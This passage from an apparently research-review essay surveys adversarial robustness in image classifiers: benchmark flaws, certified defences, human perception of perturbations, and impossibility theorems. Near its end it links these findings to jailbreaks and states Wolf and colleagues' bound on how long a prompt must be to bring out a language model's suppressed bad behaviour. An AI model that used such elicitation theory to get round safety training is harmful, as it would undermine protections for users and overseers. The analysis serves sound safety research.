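| MeanSparse on a 2023 network | CIFAR-100 | 44.78% | 42.25% | 42.66% |

Each addition seemed to gain between one and five points under standard AutoAttack, but all four networks did slightly worse than the original under a stronger attack. For the differential equation block, the stronger attack included perturbations computed on the original network. For MeanSparse, the attackers computed the gradient using a smooth substitute for the added operation, much as in the rounding example.

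False claims like these also distort the trend, making early progress look faster than it was and hiding some of the real progress that followed. Someone who relied on standard AutoAttack would think that the CIFAR-10 record was 71.28% in 2021 and that nobody had beaten it by the end of 2023. Purification's 71.29% in 2022 would fit the same flat line. The corrected record rises from 66.6% in 2021 to 71.1% in 2023, an improvement of 4.5 points.

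### What certified defences achieve

A certified defence avoids this problem as long as its proof is sound. A common way to get a proof is interval bound propagation, which follows ranges of values through the network instead of a single image. Each pixel becomes an interval containing every value the attacker may give it. Each layer then turns the intervals it receives into new ones wide enough to contain every possible output. If the right label's score interval lies entirely above every other label's, no allowed perturbation can change the answer.

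The linear "cat" classifier described earlier gave its image a score of 0.8, and an attacker who could change each value by up to 8/255 could move that score by 0.96. The resulting interval, from −0.16 to 1.76, includes negative scores, so the image gets no certificate. With an allowance of 2/255, the attacker can move the score by only 0.24, so the interval runs from 0.56 to 1.04, which proves that the label stays "cat".

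The interval is exact for this simple classifier. It is usually much too wide for a network with many layers, because the method assumes that the internal values can all be at their worst at once. Developers therefore train the network to keep its intervals narrow, which usually lowers its clean accuracy.

*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) adds an adversarially trained "teacher" network to this kind of training. The "student" network learns to give the same answers on attacked images as the teacher gives on clean ones, while a second part of the loss penalises wide intervals. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the student has a certified accuracy of 35.8% and a clean accuracy of 53.7%.

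The teacher seems better by every ordinary measure, with 73.6% clean accuracy and 42.0% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. But when Melis and colleagues tried to certify it, their verification program could not prove it robust on any of the first ten images within its limit of 1,000 seconds. The teacher may well be more robust than the student, but nobody can prove it. The student's true robust accuracy is known almost exactly, because the upper bound from AutoAttack, 36.7%, is less than a percentage point above the certified figure.

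Certificates are much easier to get for smaller perturbations and simpler images. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, the same method reaches 65.1% certified accuracy, compared with 56.0% for plain interval training. On handwritten digits it reaches 94.0%, even with perturbations as large as 0.3 per pixel value. On TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, it reaches only 28.2% at 1/255. The proofs also depend on the software that checks them, and Talluri notes that researchers have found bugs in three established verification programs.

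Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the standard perturbation limit of 8/255 has risen little. RobustBench lists a network from 2020 with a provable accuracy of 32.2%. Carefully tuned plain interval training now gives 35.3%, and Melis and colleagues' more elaborate method adds only about half a point. The best result in their comparison is 40.4%, from SortNet, a network whose design limits how much its outputs can change when its inputs change. Even SortNet mislabels about 45% of unaltered photographs.

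## Whether the benchmark poses the wrong problem

On the leaderboard, a picture of a horse is still scored as a horse after an attacker has changed each pixel value by up to 8/255. If the changed picture no longer looks like a horse, a network can lose marks for giving the same answer as a person. Part of the stall would then come from a fault in the test, and better defences could not remove it. To look for such a fault, Bartoldson and colleagues extrapolated from more than 200 training runs to estimate where robust accuracy would level off, and asked people to label the images that fooled their best network.

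### The predicted ceiling

For the extrapolation they trained eight networks of one general design, with 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images. They also varied the quality of the images, which they measured with FID, a score for how far a set of synthetic images differs statistically from real ones. A score of 0 would mean no measurable difference, and their image sets ranged from 35.5 down to 1.65. They fitted this formula to the results:

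$$L = \frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{B'}{D^{0.23}} + E'$$

L is a loss that combines errors on clean and attacked test images, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. The first term is the loss that comes from the network being too small, and the second is the loss from having too few images. Both shrink slowly. Ten times as many images remove only about 41% of the second term. E′ is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and infinitely many images. Image quality affects the other two constants:

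$$B' = 9.89\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{-0.28}, \qquad E' = 0.48\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{0.16}$$

Worse images raise the floor, E′. They also lower B′, because there is less to gain from adding more of them.

With perfect synthetic images, the floor on the loss is 0.48. Bartoldson and colleagues converted losses into accuracies by fitting a straight line to their own runs. The line is roughly 1.26 − 0.75L, where L is the loss, and it puts the accuracy ceiling at about 90%. With images only as good as their best generator's, the same formulas give about 84%. They also fitted a more complicated formula, whose floor of 0.52 corresponds to an accuracy of about 87%. The 90% figure is therefore rough, and it comes from extrapolating far beyond any network trained so far.

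They estimated that reaching human performance, which they also put near 90%, would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end AI chips. Their own best network took a little over 10²¹. By the fitted formula, the most efficient way to use 10³⁰ operations would be to train a network of about 3 trillion parameters on about 45 trillion perfect images to distinguish ten kinds of object. They concluded that progress needs better training algorithms and network designs, because scale alone would require too much computation.

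The formula was also useful at practical sizes, because it showed that the previous record-holder was too large for the amount of data its developers used. A network less than a third as large, trained with the same amount of computation, beat it by about a percentage point.

### Images that no longer fit their labels

The ceiling might have been an artefact of the curve-fitting, so Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 of 10,000 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled their best network. Three of the researchers and GPT-4 labelled the altered images, and the three researchers then labelled the originals. On average, the researchers labelled about 64% of the altered images correctly, 25% lower than their score on the originals. If they would also have correctly labelled all 7,371 images on which the network withstood the attack, their accuracy on the whole test would be 90.5%, almost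 exactly the predicted ceiling.

The team counted an altered image as valid if at least two of the four people labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. That left 727 invalid images, or 7.3% of the test set. In 39% of these, most of the people made the same mistake as the network, because the attack had added features of another animal or object. In the rest, they could not make out anything clearly.

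Three people who already knew the dataset are a very small sample. They also mislabelled some of the originals, so the attack does not account for all of the 9.5% they would have got wrong. But AutoAttack targeted the network, not the people, so the 90.5% does not show how well people would do against an attack aimed at them. AutoAttack also reports only changes that alter the network's answer, so it would miss a change that made a cat look like a dog to people while the network still answered "cat".

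Progress since 2020 looks faster when measured against a ceiling of 90% instead of 100%. The best known robust accuracy on RobustBench rose from 65.9% in 2020 to 73.7% by 2024, which cut the gap to 90% by 32%, from 24.1 points to 16.3. The gap to 100% shrank by 23%. If the 75.0% that Wu and colleagues reported in 2025 holds up, the gap to 90% is now about 15 points, 38% less than in 2020. At the 2020 to 2024 rate, the gap to 90% would halve in about seven years and the gap to 100% in about eleven.

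But the ceiling does not explain most of the remaining error. People could still label 1,902 of the 2,629 images that fooled the network, or 72%, so the fault in the test accounts for only a little over a quarter of the network's failures. When Bartoldson and colleagues removed the invalid images from the test, scores rose to 79.5% for the network and 96.5% for people, which still left a gap of 17 points.

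Attacks that change what an image shows may also do some harm during training. Bartoldson and colleagues give an example in which the weaker attack used in adversarial training turned a picture of a horse into something between a horse and a dog. Training would still have taught the network to answer "horse". They call this finding preliminary.

### What small changes do to people

Researchers had long assumed that people were immune to changes this small. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) argued that if people can resist adversarial examples, the brain proves that robust vision is possible, but if they can't, security research should perhaps turn from making models robust to designing systems that are secure even though parts of them are not. This second possibility, raised five years before FAR.AI's post,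 is close to the non-dependence conclusion.

Elsayed and colleagues showed 38 people images for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by flickering patterns, and asked them to choose between two classes, such as cat and dog. The adversarial perturbations changed pixel values by 32/255, four times the usual limit. The team computed them on ten networks, each with an added layer that imitated how human vision blurs away from the centre of gaze. People made more mistakes on these images than on images with the same perturbation turned upside down. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, put the increase in an experiment of this design at 4 to 9 percentage points. Elsayed and colleagues found that people with unlimited time generally recognised the right object.

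Veerabadran and colleagues then removed the time limit and used changes of only 2/255 to 16/255. Each participant saw two nearly identical versions of one picture, such as an omelette, and picked the more cat-like. One version had been altered towards "cat" and the other towards a different class. At 2/255, people picked the version that the attack favoured 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. A network not used to make the images did so 85.3% of the time. When asked to name the object in a single image, people made few errors even at 16/255. People could therefore detect something in the perturbations, but it rarely changed what they saw.

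*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* disputes some of the evidence that people and networks share a weakness. It reports that people agreed only weakly with networks on adversarial images, and that agreement fell almost to chance once the experimenters controlled for the choice of images and the answer options.

*Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) found a much larger effect using perturbations computed on adversarially trained networks. People saw each image for 200 milliseconds and chose among nine kinds of animal. With the largest perturbations, which had an overall length of 30, about 90% of the answers no longer matched the original picture. When the perturbation was aimed at a particular animal, people chose that animal 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Perturbations of the same size from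 an ordinary network had almost no effect. Viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds made little difference.

Invalid images became a problem only recently, partly because networks have become more robust. An attack can fool an ordinary network with changes that look like noise, but to fool a robust one it has to change features that people also use to recognize what is in the picture. As networks improve, more of the attacks that still succeed will change what the picture shows.

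But Gaziv and colleagues used large changes by benchmark standards. On images of their size, a change of length 30 is as long as one that moves every pixel value by about 20/255, and the usual ImageNet limit is 4/255, so their result does not show that the ImageNet benchmark contains many invalid images. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) gives two examples of small CIFAR-100 images changed at 8/255, a house that came to look like a road and a sea that came to look like a mountain. The note disputes a report that one defence was broken, and two images cannot show how common the problem is.

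### Ignoring changes that matter

An allowance that is too large also rewards networks for wrong answers. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) defines, for each image, the smallest change that makes people see a different class. A network that changes its answer when the allowance is below that size has made a mistake, but when the allowance is above it, the benchmark requires the network to keep its old answer on some images that now show something else.

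Pixel values in images of handwritten digits run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), so an attacker who could change each value by 0.5 could turn every digit into the same grey square. Tramèr and colleagues tested a network proven to be at least 87% accurate for changes of up to 0.4 per pixel. One of them edited 50 digits by hand within that limit, and for 88% of these, most of the human judges agreed on a new digit. The network agreed with the judges on only 12% of the edited digits. The proof was correct, but it covered many images whose original labels were no longer correct.

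The same thing happened at 0.3, a common limit for digits. On the altered digits that people read differently from the originals, an ordinary network agreed with people 33% of the time, while an adversarially trained network never did. Along with irrelevant changes, it had learned to ignore some that affect how people read the digit.

A fixed limit on pixel changes will be too loose for some images and too tight for others, and no simple measure of distance avoids this problem. Tramèr and colleagues proved that constructing a distance that always puts images of the same class closer together than images of different classes is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier. Anyone who had such a distance could classify a new image by finding the nearest labelled one.

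How much this matters depends on how large a change the benchmark allows. For CIFAR-10, Tramèr and colleagues cite research in which changes of 25/255 reliably fooled people. At 8/255, about a third of that, Bartoldson and colleagues found that 7.3% of the images were invalid. The standard benchmark is therefore still a fair test of networks that score around 75%. It will become a bad test as scores approach 90%, since a network that scored 97% would probably be failing to respond to changes that people can see.

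### Attackers who ignore the limit

Even with perfect labels, the benchmark might describe an attacker who does not exist. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, looked for a real system whose attackers would have to keep their changes too small to notice, and could not find a compelling example. Someone illegally streaming a boxing match can crop the picture to get past an automated copyright check, because viewers don't mind. Spammers make their images from scratch, so they have no original to stay close to. An attacker who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign with a bag or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works from every angle.

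To show how little the usual defences help against such people, they took the best defence for handwritten digits at the time, by Mądry and colleagues, and changed only the background, with no limit on the size of the change. Accuracy fell to 0%, though the digits were still readable. They also drew lines across the digits at random angles. Without any access to the network's parameters, they needed a median of six tries to make it err.

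In the simplest attack in their paper, the attacker submits unaltered images until the network gets one wrong. Adversarial training usually makes this easier because it lowers accuracy on unaltered images. The network from Bartoldson and colleagues mislabels 6.3% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images, so an attacker would need about 16 tries on average. The best ordinary classifiers mislabel 0.5%, so an attacker would need about 200.

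Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, disagreed with the others about how much weight to give this. He thought the total number of errors matters less than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them and use them on other models. The choice between networks should then depend on how often they are attacked. An ordinary network gets almost every attacked image wrong. By the leaderboard figures, the network from Bartoldson and colleagues therefore makes fewer mistakes overall once attackers supply more than about 7% of the images, provided they keep their changes within 8/255.

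Gilmer and colleagues' objection is mainly about security, and they accept that small perturbations may be worth studying for other reasons. In a footnote, Goodfellow defends such work as basic research that could later help with security. The objection still weakens the argument from slow progress. If the benchmark has little to do with real attackers, the nine thousand papers on it and similar problems can't all be counted as attempts at the problem that matters.

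### Robustness to several attacks at once

A natural remedy is to train against more kinds of attack, but this has a drawback. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) trained a CIFAR-10 network against changes of up to 4/255 per pixel value, and it kept 71.0% accuracy against that attack. Accuracy fell to 8.7% when the attacker could use either that attack or a rotation of up to 30 degrees combined with a shift of up to three pixels, whichever worked. It fell to 16.4% when the second option was instead to change pixel values within a limit on the sum of all the changes, which allows large changes to a few pixels.

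Training on both kinds of attack recovered most of the loss, reaching 65.7% for the first pair and 61.1% for the second. Both figures are lower than those separate networks achieved against each attack alone. Attackers can also combine methods. Rotating an image slightly and then changing its pixels within a reduced limit lowered the 65.7% to 56.0%.

Tramèr and Boneh proved that a conflict of this kind is unavoidable for one artificial dataset. Each input has one value that usually matches the label and many others that lean towards the label so slightly that they are informative only when summed. An attacker who can change every value a little can reverse all the slight leanings but can't flip the one strong value, while an attacker who can change one value a lot can flip the strong value but barely affects the sum. Whichever source of information a classifier uses, one of the attackers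 can corrupt it. Averaged over the two attacks, no classifier for this dataset does better than one that always gives the same answer.

Real photographs contain far more information than these simple datasets, and Tramèr and Boneh caution that results on such datasets need not mean adversarial examples are inevitable in practice. Their own experiments suggest a milder trade-off, usually 5 to 10 percentage points of extra error. Later methods have not removed it. *RAMP* (2024), which trains against three kinds of perturbation limit on CIFAR-10, still reports conflicts between them and a loss of clean accuracy for every defence. Success at 8/255 therefore seems unlikely to bring general robustness, since training against each new kind of attack appears to be necessary and to slightly reduce robustness to the others.

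### Whether a failing input exists, or what it costs to find

The benchmark counts an image as a failure if AutoAttack finds one perturbation that works, however much effort that takes. Many real defenders only need to make attacks unprofitable.

If each attempt costs an attacker c and works with probability p, a success costs c/p on average, and the attacker has no financial reason to try unless a success is worth more than that. At $1 per attempt and a one-in-ten success rate, a success costs $10. A defence that cuts the success rate to one in a thousand raises the cost to $1,000. Inputs that fool the model still exist, so a test that only checks whether they exist could give both systems a score of zero.

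Some defences already work like this. Gilmer and colleagues note that companies often use statistical malware detectors while assuming that a motivated attacker could fool them. The detectors still catch known malware from unsophisticated attackers, and they help send suspicious files to the right experts. Similarly, one spam filter caught messages in which spammers had deliberately misspelt the words that filters look for. It was worth having because many spammers were using that trick, even though there was still no perfect spam filter years later.

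The cost of an attack deters attackers less when V is very large, as it would be for someone who wanted to cause a catastrophe. That cost also falls if one attacker can publish a method that others can reuse, or can practise on a copy of the model for free.

The objection that the benchmark poses the wrong problem is weakest for some helper models. When training pushes a system towards whatever a reward model scores highly, the developer's own training run searches for the reward model's failures, and no attacker has to decide whether another million attempts are worthwhile. Gilmer and colleagues describe adversarial robustness as an instance of Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops being useful once it becomes a target. Asking whether a failing input exists may be close to the right question for a reward model under heavy optimization.

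### When failing the easy test is bad news

Defenders of the benchmark can accept most of these criticisms. Goodfellow and colleagues meant small perturbations as an easily measured toy problem, and hoped that a solution would carry over to other problems. Rando and colleagues describe robustness to small perturbations as necessary but not sufficient for robustness in general. If a real attacker can make every change that the benchmark allows and more, a model that fails the benchmark can't resist the real attacker either. On this view, the unrealistic limits on the benchmark's attacker make the stall more worrying, because researchers have not managed to stop even an attacker that restricted.

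The reply holds as long as the altered images keep their labels. Most CIFAR-10 images do at a perturbation size of 8/255, and the network's 17-point deficit on valid images supports the reply. The reply fails for handwritten digits at a perturbation size of 0.4, because a model that classifies the altered images as people do has to fail the test.

The problem remains when larger and more visible changes are allowed, provided that people can still recognise the object. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that six people who labelled photographs covered with geometric patterns stayed above 93% accuracy at every level of difficulty. Many models' accuracy dropped sharply from the easy level on. An adversarially trained model did much better than those models, so the training had some value beyond the kind of attack that the benchmark measures.

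The reply also depends on the real attacker having everything the benchmark's attacker has, including a complete copy of the network. Many attackers can only send inputs to a company's server, and the company can limit their attempts. A model can do badly on the benchmark and still do noticeably better against attackers with less access. Mądry and colleagues' network kept 64.2% accuracy against perturbations computed on a second network, which was trained independently with the same adversarial method, compared with 45.8% against their strongest direct attack.

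This logic does not apply directly to jailbreaks. An image classifier's correct answer depends on the picture the attacker started from, so researchers had to limit the attacker's changes to ones that preserve that answer. A language model should never give instructions for a weapon, whatever the prompt, so Rando and colleagues see no equivalent starting point and no meaningful limit on the attacker. A model could in principle refuse every dangerous request and still mistake an altered picture of a cat for a dog. The image results are therefore evidence about jailbreaks by analogy. Adversarial training made slow progress on a problem with a clear goal and an exact limit on the attacker, both of which jailbreaks lack.

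## What the impossibility theorems prove

The argument from slow progress holds only if robustness is intractable. A stall can only suggest that it is, while a theorem could prove it. Researchers have published many theorems about the limits of robustness since 2018, but "intractable" can mean several things, and no single theorem covers them all.

Robustness may be impossible for any system, or possible only for a system that makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs. A system that is both robust and accurate may exist but take too much data or computation to find. Or the available data and computation may be enough, and nobody has worked out how to build a robust system. Only the first possibility would make all further work on robustness pointless. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018) give a similar list in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, but they treat data and computation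 separately and leave out the loss of accuracy.

Most of the theorems are about whether a failing input exists. FAR.AI's low bar requires ruling out only exploits that could in practice cause a catastrophe, so it may still be achievable when a theorem applies.

### Impossible for any system

The main impossibility theorems rely on concentration of measure. In many high-dimensional spaces, any set that takes up a reasonable share of the space is close to almost every point. If a model's errors form such a set, almost every input is close to an error.

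Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied adversarial examples on an artificial task in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*. The data were points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3, and a network had to decide which sphere a point was on. After training on 50 million points, the network made no mistakes on 20 million new ones. A gradient attack that moved points only along the inner sphere still found errors, at an average distance of 0.18 from the starting points, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

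Suppose a model mislabels a share μ of the inner sphere in n dimensions. Gilmer and colleagues proved that the average distance d from a random point to the nearest error is at most roughly

$$d \approx \frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Here Φ⁻¹(1−μ) is the number of standard deviations above the mean that a normally distributed quantity exceeds with probability μ. With 500 dimensions and a 1% error rate, the distance is 2.33/22.4, or about 0.10. With one error in a million, it is 4.75/22.4, or about 0.21. Cutting the error rate by a factor of ten thousand therefore only doubles the distance. The errors are furthest from everything else when they form a cap around one pole. But in 500 dimensions nearly all of a sphere's surface lies close to the equator, so even a cap with 1% of the surface reaches almost to the equator.

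This limit does not apply to a model with no errors. Bubeck and colleagues pointed out that a simple classifier can label every point correctly by measuring its distance from the centre. Gilmer and colleagues trained a suitably designed network that also reached a perfect solution with 50 million training points, though not with one million. Robustness on the spheres is therefore possible, but it requires an extremely low ordinary error rate.

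The geometric limits on robustness seem to be less strict for natural images. For handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that contained 1% of the digits and lay an average distance of 6.59 from the digits. An ordinary network with a 0.7% error rate had errors at an average distance of 1.3. Geometry would therefore allow a network with a similar error rate to be much more robust.

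Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a version for a much wider range of data. They treated an image as a point in a cube with one dimension per pixel value. Let U be the highest density of a class of images, compared with a density of 1 for images whose pixels are independent random noise. Choose a class that the classifier assigns to at most half of the cube. The classifier then either mislabels a random image from that class or has an adversarial example within a distance ε of it, with a probability of at least

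$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-2\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}$$

Changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 moves it a distance of 1.74. If the images were pure noise, U would be 1 and the probability would be within one in a billion of 100%. But the guarantee disappears once U passes about 2 billion. In 3,072 dimensions, U would be that large if the images filled a cube whose sides were only 0.7% shorter than the full cube's. Photographs are likely to be far more concentrated than that, because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values.

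The formula is weaker still when the attacker can change each pixel value by at most 8/255, as on the benchmark. It then gives a negative probability even for pure noise. Shafahi and colleagues derived a tighter version, but it is useful only for classes that take up a small part of the cube.

*Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?* calls its title question "ill-posed" because the answer depends on the data, the attacker and the way of measuring distance, and nobody knows the exact distribution of natural images. It suggests that the limits for complex images may be worse than people expect. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) tried to estimate the limits from real handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. In most settings, the best robust models of the time made far more errors than concentration alone would require.

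Newer work has not closed this gap. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) proves that a robust classifier requires the data of at least one class to be concentrated, and this same concentration weakens Shafahi and colleagues' guarantee. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (2025) proves that adversarial examples exist for a common type of image network, but the proof covers only networks with random parameters. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, calls the result for spheres "a warning about geometry, not a proof that real-image robustness is impossible".

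People are evidence against outright impossibility, as Bubeck and colleagues argued. If photographs were spread out like points on a high-dimensional sphere, people could not recognise most of them after a change of 8/255, but they usually can. However, nobody can attack a person's brain as directly as a network, so human robustness has not been tested as thoroughly.

These theorems do not rule out the low bar either, because they count every wrong label as a failure. Shafahi and colleagues noted that a classifier might escape them by answering "don't know" on most of the cube. An attacker could still push images into the "don't know" region, which would make the classifier less useful. But if a helper model is used to approve or block dangerous actions, a wrong approval could kill people, which is much worse than the delay from a needless "don't know".

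### Impossible without losing accuracy

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, invented a task in which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. Each example has a label of +1 or −1. It also has one strong feature, again +1 or −1, that matches the label 95% of the time, and many weak features, each very slightly correlated with the label.

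Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, each equal to 0.03 times the label plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. One feature alone is almost useless for predicting the label. But averaging all 10,000 shrinks the noise to a standard deviation of 0.01, so the average is typically three standard deviations from zero on the correct side. A classifier that uses only this average is right 99.9% of the time.

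An attacker who can change every feature by up to 0.06 can shift the weak features from being centred on +0.03 to being centred on −0.03, and the classifier is then right only 0.1% of the time. The attacker can't flip the strong feature, which would take a change of more than 1. A classifier that uses only the strong feature therefore has 95% accuracy with or without the attack.

Combining the two kinds of feature does not help much. In 5% of unaltered examples, the strong feature points to the wrong label and the weak features point to the right one. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy misclassifies only 1% of all examples, so it can get at most a fifth of these conflicts wrong. It must therefore follow the weak features in at least 80% of them.

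The attacker creates identical-looking conflicts in the 95% of examples where the strong feature is right. The classifier can't tell the two situations apart, so it again sides with the weak features at least 80% of the time, and is now wrong. Its robust accuracy is at most 20% of 95%, which is 19%. In general, if the strong feature is right with probability p and the classifier's clean error is δ, its robust accuracy is at most δ·p/(1−p). When p is 95%, this gives:

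| Clean accuracy | Highest possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 99% | 19% |
| 98% | 38% |
| 97% | 57% |
| 96% | 76% |
| 95% | 95% |

More data would not change these figures, because the proof holds even for a classifier built with perfect knowledge of the distribution. But the result depends on the strong feature being wrong 5% of the time. If that feature always matched the label, a classifier could use it alone and score perfectly on both measures.

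Tsipras and colleagues did not prove that photographs are like this. On CIFAR-10, clean and robust accuracy have risen together since 2018, so the earlier networks had not reached such a limit. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) proves that the conflict disappears if images of different classes are always far enough apart, because a classifier can then label every image by the nearer class and be right even after an attack.

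CIFAR-10 probably comes close to meeting this condition but doesn't fully meet it. The invalid images that Bartoldson and colleagues found suggest that nearly 3% of the test images have another image within 8/255 that people take for something else. Accuracy and robustness therefore do seem to conflict, but far too little to explain an error rate of about 25% under attack.

Two theorems from 2026 also suggest that robustness reduces accuracy by only a limited amount. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) shows that if the attacker can change inputs by ε, robustness moves the boundary between two classes away from its most accurate position by at most an amount proportional to √ε, or to ε if the original boundary is smooth enough. The proof requires a model flexible enough to represent complicated boundaries.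 *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) proves that even a classifier that knows the data distribution loses some accuracy in the worst case.

People are more robust than networks, but this does not refute the trade-off. Tsipras and colleagues pointed out that people are also less accurate on some benchmarks, perhaps because they ignore fragile features that networks use. A developer can meet the low bar despite the trade-off. In the invented task, a developer who gives up about five points of clean accuracy gets a classifier that this attacker can't affect.

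### Too costly in data, computation or model size

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved that robustness can require much more data than ordinary accuracy. In their main example, each class is a cloud of points scattered around its own centre in d dimensions. They set the scatter so that a classifier can reach 99% clean accuracy from a single example. To be robust against an attacker who can change each value by a fixed small amount, a classifier needs about √d times as many examples, ignoring constants and a logarithmic factor. With much less data, no training method does better under attack than always giving the same answer.

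A single example is a very noisy estimate of a cloud's centre. On new, unaltered points the errors in the estimate mostly cancel out, but an attacker can make them all add up. Averaging many examples shrinks the errors until they are too small for the attacker to exploit. If d is the number of values in an image, √d is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, and about 390 for a 224 × 224 colour image.

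Schmidt and colleagues' other example shows how much this depends on the data. If every value is exactly +1 or −1, a classifier can round each input to the nearer of the two, which removes any small perturbation, and the extra data is no longer necessary. Images of handwritten digits, which are mostly pure black and white, are close to this case, but photographs are not. When Schmidt and colleagues adversarially trained a network on CIFAR-10, it learned to resist attacks on nearly all its training images but on only 47% of test images. A shortage of data would produce this gap, and the later gains from millions of synthetic images support that explanation.

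Bubeck and colleagues argued that data is unlikely to be the main obstacle. They proved that if a robust classifier exists, the number of examples needed to find one grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate classifiers. For inputs with d values, Schmidt and colleagues' clouds correspond to about 2^d candidates, so roughly d examples are enough. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and the dataset has 5,000 training images for each class. But the learner in the proof tests every candidate, and 2^3,072 is about 10^925, far too many to test in practice.

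This raises the possibility that a modest amount of data is enough to learn a robust classifier, but that finding it takes too much computation. Bubeck and colleagues proved that this happens in a task they constructed, at least for algorithms that learn only from averages over the data. Most standard training methods, including gradient descent, work this way. The task hides two well-separated groups in a few randomly chosen directions of a cloud of normally distributed points. The groups are shaped so that most simple averages look the same as they would without them. A simple linear rule can classify the points accurately but not robustly. A modest number of examples is enough to identify a robust rule, but to find it, an algorithm that learns only from averages must request a number of them that grows exponentially with the dimension.

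The theorem shows that a computational barrier to robustness can exist, but not that one exists for classifying photographs. Adversarial training uses gradient descent and reaches about 74% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, so no such barrier prevents robust classification of most of those photographs. Computational limits can also help the defender. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019) constructs a task in which adversarial examples exist but an attacker with realistic computing power can't find them. That would meet FAR.AI's low bar, although again only for an artificial task.

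Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, derived a minimum size for the model. Suppose a model with p parameters fits n training examples in d dimensions so closely that it also fits some of the random noise in their labels. They proved that its sensitivity L, the most its output can change per unit of change in the input, is at least about

$$L \gtrsim \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

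When the data's dimension d is high, a function with low sensitivity L is nearly constant over most of the data, so its chance of fitting n random labels is only about e^(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly e^p distinct functions, so p has to be at least about nd/L² for one of them to fit. A model with n parameters can fit the data, but fitting it smoothly takes about n × d parameters.

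Bubeck and Sellke applied this to real images in a passage they called "highly speculative". They assumed that photographs vary in far fewer independent ways than they have pixels, and estimated that a robust ImageNet network would need 10 to 100 billion parameters, when the robust networks of the time had 0.1 to 1 billion. Wang and colleagues later reached 71% robust accuracy with a billion parameters, so a network smaller than the estimate can still classify most images correctly under attack.

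The law gives the size a network needs to be robust, but reaching that size doesn't guarantee robustness. Bubeck and Sellke also pointed out that the law doesn't apply if a developer stops training before the model starts to fit the noise. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) extends the law from numerical predictions to class labels. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (2026) works out explicit constants for the original law, including a factor of 1/512 on the minimum sensitivity, so the proven bound is much weaker than the simple formula suggests.

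The example of human vision does not settle whether any of these demands is too great. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) accepts human vision as proof that robust classifiers exist, but warns against concluding that a machine can learn one from a training set. It describes a family of tasks in which a perfectly robust classifier always exists and an ordinary algorithm always reaches perfect clean accuracy, and argues that even this does not guarantee a way to learn the robust classifier. As for the low bar, heavy demands may deter a company that labels photographs but not a government trying to prevent a catastrophe. All these theorems also concern robustness on typical inputs, which is more than the low bar requires.

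### Merely unsolved

No theorem can show that a problem is merely unsolved, but that explanation becomes more likely as other explanations fail to fit natural data. So far, none of them fits well enough to account for most of the errors on the benchmark. Even the estimate by Bartoldson and colleagues that human-level robustness would take 10³⁰ operations is a projection for current methods, and a better algorithm could reduce that number.

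Theorists do not claim to be close to such an algorithm. *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (2026) describes robust training of large modern systems as "far from reach" and the theory for provable guarantees as even further behind. It lists as an open question whether accuracy and robustness must conflict even for normally distributed data, one of the simplest cases.

### Prompts that bring out whatever behaviour remains

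*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) treats a language model as a mixture of a well-behaved component and a badly behaved one. Safety training makes the weight of the bad component, α, very small. The attacker writes a prompt in the style of the bad component, and each sentence raises the probability, under the model, that the text comes from that component.

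Let β measure how strongly an average sentence of this kind favours the bad component, so that each sentence multiplies the odds by about e^β. Wolf and colleagues proved that some prompt can bring the model's behaviour within ε of the bad component's, on a scale from −1 to +1, with a length in sentences of

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \log 4\right)$$

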